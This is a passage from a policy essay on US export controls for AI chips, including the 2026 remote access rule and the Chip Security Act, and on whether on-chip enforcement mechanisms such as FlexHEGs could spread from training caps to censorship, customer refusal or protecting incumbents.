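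On the four dimensions, this step removed targets but added money to what the government could demand through the system. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who use American chips will remain dependent on them. That argument supports selling the chips but not taking a quarter of the price, because a chip is equally useful to an army whether or not the seller has paid the US Treasury. The payments therefore gave the licensing system a new purpose. People who look only for stricter rules can easily miss this kind of extension.

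Members of Congress objected to the sales. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block individual export licences. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it and agreed with a post saying that it would restrict the President. A separate proposal, the Gain AI Act, would have made chip companies serve American customers before foreign ones, turning a security control into a way of allocating scarce goods. Lawmakers dropped it from the 2025 defence bill after NVIDIA lobbied against it.

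### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. A rule that BIS put into force on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. As an interim final rule, it is in effect while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the purpose as preventing certain foreign actors from using American computing technology to threaten US security and foreign policy interests. The text calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says it will undermine the ability of companies from the listed countries to train advanced models. (Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

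A company that wants to ship covered chips to a foreign data centre now has to go through several steps:

1. It asks the data centre for the results of its customer checks, including whether anyone in China, Macau or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.
2. It adds up the TPP that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those countries can use there, counting linked data centres as one.
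3. If the total exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, it applies for a licence, which BIS considers case by case.
4. If the data centre won't or can't supply the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 500 H100s to a Chinese games company and 300 to another Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The total is 800, just over the threshold. Under the wording quoted in National Law Review (2026), the licence requirement depends on which data centre receives the chips, so the centre's next shipment could need a licence even if it were for a French customer.

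An operator also needs a licence if its data centre starts serving such companies above the threshold after delivery, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also intends the rule to cover customers from elsewhere that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. BIS removed the control on model weights in the same rule, but under this reading the rule could still restrict some trade in models through the chips they run on.

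Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list after consulting other officials. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. The exemption makes some sense as a measure against smuggling, because American courts can punish American companies more easily than foreign ones, but it also gives American cloud companies in Malaysia an advantage over Malaysian ones. It does not cover remote access, so an American operator abroad still needs a licence to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

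The remote access requirement has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content, for example on shopping sites and social media. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. Whether a licence is required can therefore depend on what the chips are used for. BIS relies on exporters' reports for this information, and a chip that only counted operations could not be used to verify those reports.

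The rule extended the system in three dimensions, and arguably in all four. Its new targets are the data centres and the five countries. It collects new data, since sellers must now know their customers' customers. Its new sanctions include those BIS threatens against countries that tolerate evasion, such as import restrictions. It arguably also added users, since Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

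Its central part still closes a loophole. If the purpose is to keep powerful AI computing from Chinese companies, letting them rent the chips defeats it just as much as letting them buy the chips.

### How far the threshold is from a training cap

Five of NVIDIA's newer racks of 72 chips would exceed the threshold, according to National Law Review. If 750 H100s, roughly the threshold, each sustain 40% of their peak speed, together they perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so

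750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 2% of 10^26. It would be enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, which is useful but far from the frontier. The table compares the threshold with two other amounts, using the same assumptions.

| Amount of computing | Number of chips | Training compute in 90 days | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
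| Remote access threshold (2026) | about 750 H100s | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2% |
| Small-order allowance per customer per year, Diffusion Rule (2025) | about 1,700 H100s | 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
| Chips approved for Tencent by May 2026 | 150,000, if all were H200s | 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 470% |

The remote access rule applies based on who the customer is, not the size of the training run. A French company working on its own behalf could rent 100,000 H100s in Malaysia and pass 10^26 FLOP within a month without needing a licence under the rule. If a Chinese company rented 800 of them to run a customer-service chatbot, the rule would apply to the provider.

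BIS can fairly reply that it never meant to write a training cap, since it also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, and a training total is the wrong measure for that. A low threshold also leaves room for error, because a company might rent from several data centres that each believe they are its only supplier. But security alone doesn't easily explain why the same department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, about 200 times the amount that now triggers a licence for renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. The simplest explanation is that different officials were in charge. WilmerHale sees the announcement's wording about who wrote the rule as a sign of a split within the government.

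### The dispute over BIS's authority

In 2009 BIS advised that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given the agency power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of its new interim final rule on remote access.

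BIS has a stronger legal case for controlling new shipments than chips already installed abroad, since export rules have long restricted goods according to their intended use. If the operator of a chip installed in Malaysia since 2024 signs a new tenant who puts it to a prohibited use, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, even though the chip has not moved. Anyone who challenges this in court would face the same limits on judicial review as Changji Esquel did. The AI Overwatch Act would reduce the uncertainty if it passes with its remote access provisions, some of which the White House added, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

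A second dispute is over what the October 2023 rule covered. The rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China or the other listed countries. Many companies took this to mean chips that such an entity would receive. In November 2026 BIS wrote that the requirement "is not, and has never been" limited in this way, and that it also applies when the entity is the main remote user, with more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. BIS added that companies that had broken the rule under this reading should report themselves. A data centre that rented 6,000 of its 10,000 chips to a Chinese company in 2024 might therefore have involved its supplier in a violation without either of them knowing.

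BIS's reading of the word "for" is possible, but companies had good reason to read it more narrowly, given the 2009 advice and BIS's own support for a new law. National Law Review calls BIS's interpretation retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past data-centre deals contestable.

The 50% test comes closer to function creep in Koops's sense than anything else in the history of the chip rules. BIS published the new threshold as a change and asked for comments, but it presented the 50% test as what the law had always meant, so by its account there was no change to discuss. The test isn't a full case of creep because it still serves the old purpose, but an agency could introduce a new purpose in the same way.

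### The Chip Security Act

All these rules depend on people to obey and enforce them. The Chip Security Act would add technical checks on where chips are, but its text has become much narrower since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it. The table compares his *Chip Security Act* (2025) with the version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June 2026.

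| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days | A means of verifying illegal diversion within a year, which can be an on-site audit |
| Methods to study for later requirements | Checking a chip's workload, and changing how illicitly acquired chips function | Preventing tampering, and any other suitable method against unauthorised use |
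| Broadest aim of later requirements | Any national security or foreign policy objective the Commerce Secretary considers appropriate | American technology leadership |
| Off-switches | No mention | Nothing directs the Secretary to require them |

The original bill would have allowed almost any later extension of the control. It included workload checks, which could show what a customer was computing, and its aim covered any foreign policy objective, which ruled out no use. Both provisions were gone by June 2026, so opponents and drafters had narrowed the control before anyone built it. The House committee that handled the bill approved a substitute by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

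The remaining protection does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as an off-switch or a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area). Under the June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the Secretary to require one, which only removes any duty to do so. Another clause preserves the Secretary's powers under other laws. Both versions would also let the department keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and later rules could use this new data.

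The Semiconductor Industry Association objects that the mechanisms are untested, and Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) repeats the objection. That objection has been weaker since NVIDIA released Fleet Intelligence, at least for location checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, compares the proposed Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip and doubts that location checks would work reliably. Anything that runs on the chip does risk creating new vulnerabilities, but an audit by visiting inspectors doesn't.

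The Townhall column is by a former congressman who voted in 1998 to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he sees the same commercial danger in the export rules on AI chips. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. China was promoting its own chips anyway, so the export rules can't explain all of that growth. Congress loosened the satellite rules in 2012, after 14 years, which suggests that commercial losses can lead Congress to reverse a control, but slowly.

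On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on chip-making equipment to the defence bill. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that negotiators had made minimal changes to the three bills and expected to release the full package within days. Both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law.

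### Foster's plan for operating licences

Representative Bill Foster plans to propose operating licences in 2027 that resemble the offline licence and would build enforcement into the chip. A chip without a licence would not work, which is a sanction no US chip rule has had. The June 2026 text does not instruct the Commerce Department to require anything like these licences, so Foster's supporters would most likely need a separate law.

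Foster's party will control both chambers of Congress from January, which improves his chances, but he has not yet introduced a bill, and most bills fail. His plan aims to make smuggled chips useless, so a chip would need to check only whether its owner is authorised. The plan would not cap the computation used to train a model. If Congress adopted it, the first limit built into AI chips would separate permitted customers from forbidden ones from the day it was switched on.

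## What it would take to extend a training cap to content, customers or competitors

Under Foster's plan, a chip would check only whether its owner was authorised. A FlexHEG, the proposed secure enclosure with updatable rules, could enforce that check, a training cap or many other rules, because authorised parties could replace its software. Nobody has deployed one. David Dalrymple conceived the idea, and he and three colleagues described it in a three-part report in April 2025 for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The report is detailed enough to show what someone would have to change to extend a training cap to content, customers or competitors.

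### How a FlexHEG would enforce a cap

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing an AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof housing with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside, so it can read the data and instructions going in and out. In the strictest version, described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), instructions can reach the AI chip only through the guarantee processor, which can block any that would break a rule.

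To enforce a training cap, the guarantee processors would keep a running total for each model:

1. Each processor counts the operations its chip contributes to an intermediate result and attaches a signed receipt.
2. When another chip builds on that result, its processor adds its own count to the receipt, without counting any operation twice.
3. The receipts go back to the random numbers that training started from, so the total includes every chip that took part.
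4. If the next operation would take the total over the cap, the processor blocks it.

Suppose three groups of chips have contributed 2, 3 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP to one model, for a total of 9 × 10^25. Under a cap of 10^26, the chips would not complete a further stage of 2 × 10^25. A regulator would need to learn only that the total was below the cap.

If sensors such as a fine mesh of wires detected tampering, a circuit in the housing would erase the secret keys. In some versions, it would also destroy the chip with a surge of voltage or a small charge of reactive powder. The designers would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely. Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably break into the best enclosures available today.

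### Who would approve the updates

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest giving signing keys to a small set of "approvers", probably major states or groups of states. New rules would need signatures from all of them. Each update would expire after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and a chip without a current update would lock down. If the approvers could not agree on new rules, a smaller group of them, such as a majority, could extend the old ones.

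Giving every approver a veto makes it much harder to add a new purpose. If five approvers each had an independent 50% chance of accepting a proposed purpose, all five would accept it about 3% of the time, while a majority would accept it half the time. Allies rarely decide independently, so the real difference would be smaller.

FlexHEG chips would stop at the expiry date unless the approvers acted, so one approver could withhold its signature until the others accepted a rule it wanted. Nobody had this power over BT's website filter, which did not cut off BT's customers if officials failed to renew it. Letting a majority extend the old rules would stop a single approver from doing this, but if there were only three approvers, two could still put the same pressure on the third.

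Dalrymple originally wanted the rules to limit what later rules could contain, for example by prohibiting any requirement to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a computer to recognise one, then enforce the definition with firmware that nobody could later correct. The people setting the rules might also decline to bind themselves. And Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change how the chips accept later updates, so the approvers could remove the requirement for unanimous approval if they all agreed to do so.

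### Uses that the designers foresee

An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), begins its list of uses with a limit on training compute. It then adds limits on the size of datasets, checks that developers have not used certain data or training methods, and licences for computations of a given size. It calls for a design that offers "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers without retooling the hardware".

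The 2025 report goes further, describing chips that could block the training of especially risky kinds of model beyond a low compute limit, or halt training when a model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. They could refuse to run a powerful model without specified safeguards. A chip whose licence had expired might run only small jobs and models that an authority had signed as safe. The authority could also punish a developer by refusing to renew its licence. According to the report, withholding renewal is the only reliable way to switch chips off remotely, because an owner could block a signal to stop but could not forge a licence.

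Whether any of these uses would be function creep depends on the purpose for which a government adopted the system. The designers' list shows what a FlexHEG could do, but the law that introduced it would determine its proper activity in Koops's sense. If a parliament adopted it solely for a training cap, a later rule about training data would extend it beyond that purpose, even though the designers had described such a rule in 2024. But legislators could have foreseen the extension and ruled it out from the start. If the law instead gave the purpose as "AI safety", the same rule might not count as an extension.

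Petrie and colleagues also describe a path to adoption in which the purpose of the parts changes at each stage. Companies would first install them to protect their models from theft. Governments would then require them for export compliance and later, perhaps after a serious incident, use them to verify international limits on training. Because the designers have published this path, following it openly would not be function creep in the strict sense. Still, a company that installed the parts to prevent theft could end up with parts that stop its own training runs.

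### Refusing to train on a prohibited subject

Suppose a government wants chips that already enforce a training cap to refuse any training on the writings of a banned religious movement. An operation count does not reveal the subject of the data, so the rule code would need a new check. Petrie and colleagues suggest that receipts could include hashes of the training data, and that a simple check might accept only datasets that someone had audited. The chips would then allow training only on datasets from an approved list, and officials would leave out any dataset containing the banned writings. A developer with 15 trillion tokens of text would have to get all of it audited before training, which the cap does not require.

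Every approver would have to sign the update that introduced the check, but control would then depend on who signed the list of datasets. A foreign government could object to a change if each one needed every approver's signature. Letting each country's regulator sign its own list would be much quicker, but a censor would need nobody else's consent. An approver might therefore agree to a check meant to keep out instructions for making pathogens, and have no say when another country used it against a religion. Website blocking spread in much the same way, through new entries on a list.

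The government would also need legal power over what models learn, which a law limiting the amount of computation would not provide. In the United States, a ban aimed at a religious or political viewpoint would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge, while a government that already censors books would face fewer legal obstacles. Copyright owners might also benefit if chips rejected datasets containing unlicensed books, but they would first have to persuade whoever held the keys to impose that restriction.

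The ban would work mainly on large models. Petrie and colleagues expect that people will always be able to get some chips without the mechanism, and a small model doesn't need many.

### Refusing a named customer

If the cap already worked through operating licences, refusing a customer would require only a decision not to renew, with no new code. If the cap were a general rule in every chip, the approvers would first have to sign an update that added licences, because a general rule applies to all owners and is hard to target at one of them. A licence identifies a chip, not the person renting it, so singling out one tenant of a data centre would require the operator's customer records.

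Requiring several governments to sign can hurt a customer as well as protect it. Suppose three governments issue licences, and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing a particular company:

| Signatures a licence needs | Chance that the company gets no licence |
|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 3% |
| Any two | 22% |
| All three | 66% |

Requiring all three to sign makes it hard to add new restrictions, but if licences also need all three signatures, the government most hostile to a company can shut it out. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that a customer's chips would stop only if all of them refused. A government trying to disable smuggled chips would dislike this, because another state could license them.

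Refusing licences to particular companies would require less change to American law than banning a subject. Congress would have to authorise compulsory licences, but officials could then borrow the Entity List's broad test to decide whom to refuse. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft chip bill with one possible protection, a prohibition on any feature that could disable a chip's functions without due process. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act is weaker, since it only avoids directing officials to require an off-switch. Due process would not prevent refusals, but it might give a company notice and a chance to answer the evidence, which the Entity List does not offer before a listing.

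A government that keeps a list of companies it does not want supplied would benefit most. It can already stop future sales to them, and with licences it could also disable the chips they had bought before.

### Setting a threshold that only incumbents can meet

A start-up that trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 6% of a 10^26 FLOP cap. Suppose the regulator lowers the cap to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which this training run would exceed, but exempts developers that pass a yearly security audit costing $50 million. The audit would cost 1% of the budget of a developer that spends $5 billion a year, but half the budget of a start-up that spends $100 million.

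The code would need only a different limit and an exemption for licence holders, since the chips would already be measuring the size of each run. All the approvers would have to sign the change, but a state whose own leading developers could afford the audit would have little commercial reason to object. A state with only start-ups would have more reason, but could block the change only if it held a veto. Aarne and Petrie warn that under weighted voting, states with enough votes could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one rival state.

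The law might not have to change. Because better algorithms make a fixed cap less effective, legislators would probably let an agency adjust it. The agency could then give a respectable reason for lowering the cap, and that reason might be true. Outsiders could ask whether a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP now produces a model as dangerous as those the original cap was meant to stop, and whether the audit makes such a model safer. If both are true, the harm to start-ups is a side effect of enforcing the original purpose, but if the agency can show neither, it is more likely to be protecting the incumbents.

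Established developers could gain by lobbying for a demanding audit, even without access to a signing key. NVIDIA would have mixed interests because it also sells chips to start-ups.

### Critics who predict creep

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra explicitly predicts function creep. Vipra argues that effective hardware controls would let governments monitor and shut down any computing they found inconvenient, including ordinary business activity when a state favours particular companies. The article's example is facial recognition, which police can introduce to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance. Vipra also expects the controls to make it harder for new competitors to enter an already very concentrated AI market.

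The argument is more convincing about why someone would extend the controls than about how they could. It treats monitoring chips and shutting them down as parts of one policy, although a chip that only reports cannot stop anyone's work. One example from policing is also weak evidence of how often controls spread.

Vipra's other objection is that the controls could fail at their original task and still do harm. Countries that distrust American chips would develop their own, so a cap would miss the developers it was most meant to restrain. Governments and companies would still keep their new power over everyone using the controlled chips. This objection would weaken the case for a cap even if no official ever extended the cap to another purpose.

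### The designers' answers

Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system of this kind has "significant potential for abuse" and that whoever sets the rules could "very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices". The second admission supports the cost premise. Their main protections are approval by several states, designs that anyone can inspect, and a narrow scope.

Multi-party approval is the strongest of these, but it would probably arrive late. Under the designers' plan, early versions would grow out of commercial security products and American export controls. Changing the firmware on existing chips would take substantial help from the chip designers, whose signatures the chips require. So for some years, one company and one government might be able to widen the rules without anyone else's approval.

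Open designs help against hidden functions. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart roughly one finished device in a thousand and compare it with the published plans. If a manufacturer had altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of them. But inspection would not stop an extension that the approvers announce and sign.

To keep the scope narrow, Aarne and Petrie would limit enforcement to specialised AI chips, not personal devices. They would also limit any international agreement to genuine threats to international security, and write protections into national laws or even constitutions. Those protections could help a lot if they named the forbidden uses, as Germany's toll law does. Judging by the history of the Entity List, the phrase "international security" would exclude very little on its own.

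The designers also argue that refusing to build the mechanism would not prevent control. If major governments decided AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons, they would impose some form of oversight anyway, and a FlexHEG could make it less intrusive. CNAS similarly argues that without export controls, keeping advanced AI from hostile users might require an intrusive surveillance regime. The claim that more intrusive control would otherwise follow is plausible for a treaty made in an emergency. It is much weaker for a chip rule adopted earlier to enforce ordinary export policy, because comparable surveillance would be unlikely even without the rule.

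### Simpler mechanisms

Some proposals avoid much of the problem by giving the mechanism fewer functions. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to protect owners may be to use FlexHEGs only to verify claims, perhaps with voluntary commitments by owners, and without forced updates. An owner could then refuse to answer a new question, although a government could still punish the refusal by other means. But owners could also refuse to install repairs, so a flaw in the first version might never be fixed.

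Another option is a limit on how many chips may connect at high speed, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called a "fixed set". It requires no information about what the training data covers or who the customer is, so an official could not easily use it to single out a religion or a company. It would be a crude cap, since a small cluster running long enough could still exceed the total allowed.

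Even a simple design can have broad uses. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes licences that a firmware update might add within a year to existing chips with certain common security features. This design is much simpler than a FlexHEG, but it would give the regulator what it needs to refuse a named customer.

### How far chips resemble earlier systems

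AI chips resemble the older systems more closely in some respects than in others. Website blocking orders had to reach several internet providers, and CALEA applied to a whole industry of carriers. A rule on AI chips could begin with NVIDIA, so a government would have fewer companies to persuade or compel. In this respect, the older cases may understate the risk of function creep.

However, large buyers of chips have more power than BT's customers had. Petrie and Aarne report that Amazon is replacing the network cards in its NVIDIA racks with its own. They consider the network card the most promising part for adding a guarantee processor to existing designs, so a cloud company of that size could obstruct the mechanism or demand limits on it. Such buyers also have a financial reason to resist. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in normal circumstances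 and 5% to satisfy a regulation, which would be $500 million for a $10 billion data centre. A start-up that rents a few hundred chips has no such influence, and a high threshold would hurt that kind of customer most.

Foreign buyers can refuse controlled chips if they have an alternative, much as they had little reason to buy phones with the Clipper chip. CNAS (2024) lists the "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains among the risks of broad export controls. Vipra points to Chinese investment in chip design and to RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can run, which China, India and the European Union have promoted to reduce their dependence on foreign companies. The threat of lost sales could therefore discourage an American government from widening a chip rule. That threat would give less protection to customers who had already installed controlled chips, because their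 chips would stop working without updates.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a mechanism to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a chip could only count operations and limit its connections, anyone who wanted it to check training data would face much of that delay again. A FlexHEG would avoid this delay by design, because its general-purpose processor could take on new rules through an update. Extending its rules would therefore take an effort closer to adding a site to BT's blocking list than to installing the equipment Russia needed before it could slow Twitter down.

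## Limiting what a chip mechanism can observe

The guarantee processor in a FlexHEG can read everything that enters its chip, so an update is enough to give it a new rule. A designer could prevent some new rules by leaving out the sensors they would need. For example, a mechanism that only counted operations could not detect that a chip was training on a banned book, so it could not block the training, whoever held the signing key. This protection doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise, but it prevents fewer new rules than it seems to.

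### The limit stated exactly

Call each job that someone might run on the chips a workload, and include in it who runs the job and on what data. An observation function, f, gives the readings f(w) that the mechanism gets from each workload w. A rule, r, marks each workload "allow" or "block". The mechanism can enforce the rule exactly only if, for every pair of workloads,

f(w₁) = f(w₂) implies r(w₁) = r(w₂)

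A mechanism cannot treat two workloads differently if they look the same to it. Better software doesn't help, because no calculation can recover a difference that the sensors never recorded. But if a rule never distinguishes between workloads that look the same, some program could enforce it, so the observation function determines which rules a later update could introduce.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, own chips under a training cap of 10^26 FLOP, and there are four possible workloads:

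| Workload | Total computation | Owner of the chips | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Alder | Medical papers |
| 2 | 10^24 FLOP | Alder | Medical papers |
| 3 | 10^24 FLOP | Birch | Medical papers |
| 4 | 10^24 FLOP | Birch | Writings of a banned religious movement |

A rule can allow or block each workload, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible rules. How many of them the mechanism can enforce depends on what it detects:

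| What the mechanism detects | Groups it can tell apart | Rules it can enforce | Can it cap training? | Can it refuse only Birch? | Can it ban only the religious text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total computation | 2 | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Total computation and chip identity | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total computation, chip identity and training text | 4 | 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the mechanism can observe only the total, it can't distinguish workloads 2, 3 and 4, so it can't block the job on the religious text without also blocking two jobs on medical papers. But it could still block all three small jobs and allow the large one, which would benefit an established developer, so hiding the contents of a job does not protect small competitors from a badly chosen threshold.

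Limiting what a chip can observe doesn't protect unpopular customers, because real mechanisms rarely detect only the total computation. Attestation depends on each chip having its own secret key, officials license a particular chip to operate, and the seller knows who bought it. So officials could still use a chip that never examines training data to enforce rules about customers, though not rules about content. Cryptographers have designed signatures that prove a genuine device signed a message without revealing which one. A training cap could in principle use them, since enforcing it requires linking the chips that trained a model but not knowing who owns them. Officials looking for smuggled chips would object, because they need to know which chip is responding.

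The limit also applies only when the mechanism alone must enforce a rule exactly. A government that cared enough about workload 4 could stop everything Birch runs, or withhold Birch's licence until the company handed over its training data.

Even a run's total compute can reveal more than officials need to enforce a cap. They could use exact totals to target particular runs. For example, a rule against totals between 6.2 and 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP would stop the start-up's 70-billion-parameter run from the earlier example and few others. A mechanism that reports only whether a run exceeded the cap prevents this, provided officials can't keep changing the cap and checking again. Each answer can halve the range in which the true total lies, so ten answers can narrow it about a thousandfold.

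### What each design reveals

A chip needs to identify only its neighbours under a fixed limit on the bandwidth between chips, such as RAND's fixed set. Ansari describes a version, from a BIS request for comment, that would keep communication outside an authorised group of chips below 1 gigabyte a second. An H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second with its closest neighbours.

Petrie and Aarne describe two ways for chips to check one another when setting up an encrypted cluster. The chips can look up one another's keys in a local list, or they can request approval from an outside authority. The cluster works the same either way, but the approval system gives the authority a record of every cluster before its work begins.

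The H100 has counters for instructions, memory accesses, network traffic and power as well as operations, according to Ansari. A regulator that adapted the existing counters would get all of these readings, not just the total number of operations, unless the design discarded the ones the regulator didn't need.

Location checks based on signal delay show which chip replied and how far it could be from the server at most. CNAS notes that they don't reveal the chip's precise location or anything about how it is used. They can't help censor training data, but they are well suited to enforcing a rule against customers in a particular country.

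A check inside a secure enclosure can be much more detailed and still output only yes or no. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor examines the workload and signs a certificate stating that it met the rule, without revealing the developer's secrets. But limiting the output to yes or no doesn't limit what the processor can check for. The same kind of certificate could state that a run stayed under the cap or that it used no banned writings. The risk of function creep therefore depends on what the processor can read, even if nothing confidential leaves the enclosure.

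Zero-knowledge proofs have the same weakness. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) defines them as cryptographic methods that demonstrate a claim without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a run stayed under the cap without showing anyone the model or the data. Ansari reports that these proofs take too much computation to be practical for large training runs, and that one researcher has suggested using a neutral cluster that both sides trust instead. Even if the proofs became practical, a government could demand a different proof, showing that the training data contained nothing from a list of banned books.

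### Yes-or-no checks on nuclear warheads

Arms control inspectors have faced a similar problem since the early 1990s. They want to confirm that an object due to be dismantled is a real warhead, but the radiation that would prove it also reveals how the weapon works. An information barrier is a measuring system that hides the raw data and displays only pass or fail.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002. They concluded that every available measurement method could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, so they agreed on three tests: that plutonium was present, that it contained at most one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, and that its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. Their experts built a working prototype, but the US and Russian governments ended the project without putting the system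 into force, partly because they disagreed about the form in which each would submit its plutonium.

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 and first field-tested two prototypes in June 2009 (UK government, 2010). *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes tests on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. By then the device could confirm in a laboratory that the proportion of plutonium-239 was above a set level.

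A yes-or-no answer is only useful to someone who can check what produced it. In December 2010, Norwegians played the inspectors in a rehearsal at a British nuclear weapons site. For security reasons, the hosts wouldn't give them building plans or discuss how the warhead container was made. The inspectors couldn't rule out that the hosts might fake the measurement, and they left with an incomplete picture of the site.

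Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain why it is so hard to build a warhead inspection device that both sides trust. The host must be sure the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure it has no hidden switch that fakes a pass. The inspector may need to examine the device after the measurement, when it might still contain the host's secrets. They concluded that in about thirty years nobody had demonstrated a system that satisfied both sides. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) still describes the best protocol as not fully worked out.

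Kütt and Glaser's solution was to build an information barrier around a very weak computer, the Apple IIe. Its 1970s processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. The barrier could still detect subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes. Such a limited processor leaves little room for a concealed program, and nobody in the 1970s would have planted a flaw in it to cheat at an inspection that had not yet been imagined.

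Philippe and colleagues took the measurement without electronics. The host preloads each detector with the complement of the reading it expects. If two detectors should record 300 and 700 particles, the host starts them at 700 and 300. A matching object brings both to about 1,000, so the inspector learns that the object matches without learning its pattern. Because the pattern never appears in the result, nobody has to trust a computer to hide it.

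The same principle would suit a training cap, since a circuit that can do little more than add up a total can't search training text for banned ideas. FlexHEG's designers want a much more powerful processor. Petrie and Aarne think it would be useful if the guarantee processor could recheck the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, which would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. Rechecking could help catch cheating, but it needs far more computing power than counting does.

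The nuclear precedent supports the idea that two parties that distrust each other can agree in advance on a narrow question. It provides no evidence about function creep, because no arms control treaty has put warhead inspection devices into routine use. A device would also spend only a few minutes at the warhead, whereas a chip mechanism would stay in place for years and might accept updates throughout.

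### Updates and outside records

An update can widen what a mechanism observes if the chip already has the necessary connections. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each of its AI chips, and Petrie and Aarne quote a description of one that "has full access to everything in the GPU", including the memory controllers. If NVIDIA added an operation counter to that processor through firmware, only the firmware would stop the processor from also reading the model. An update could then change what the mechanism observes as easily as it could change the mechanism's rule.

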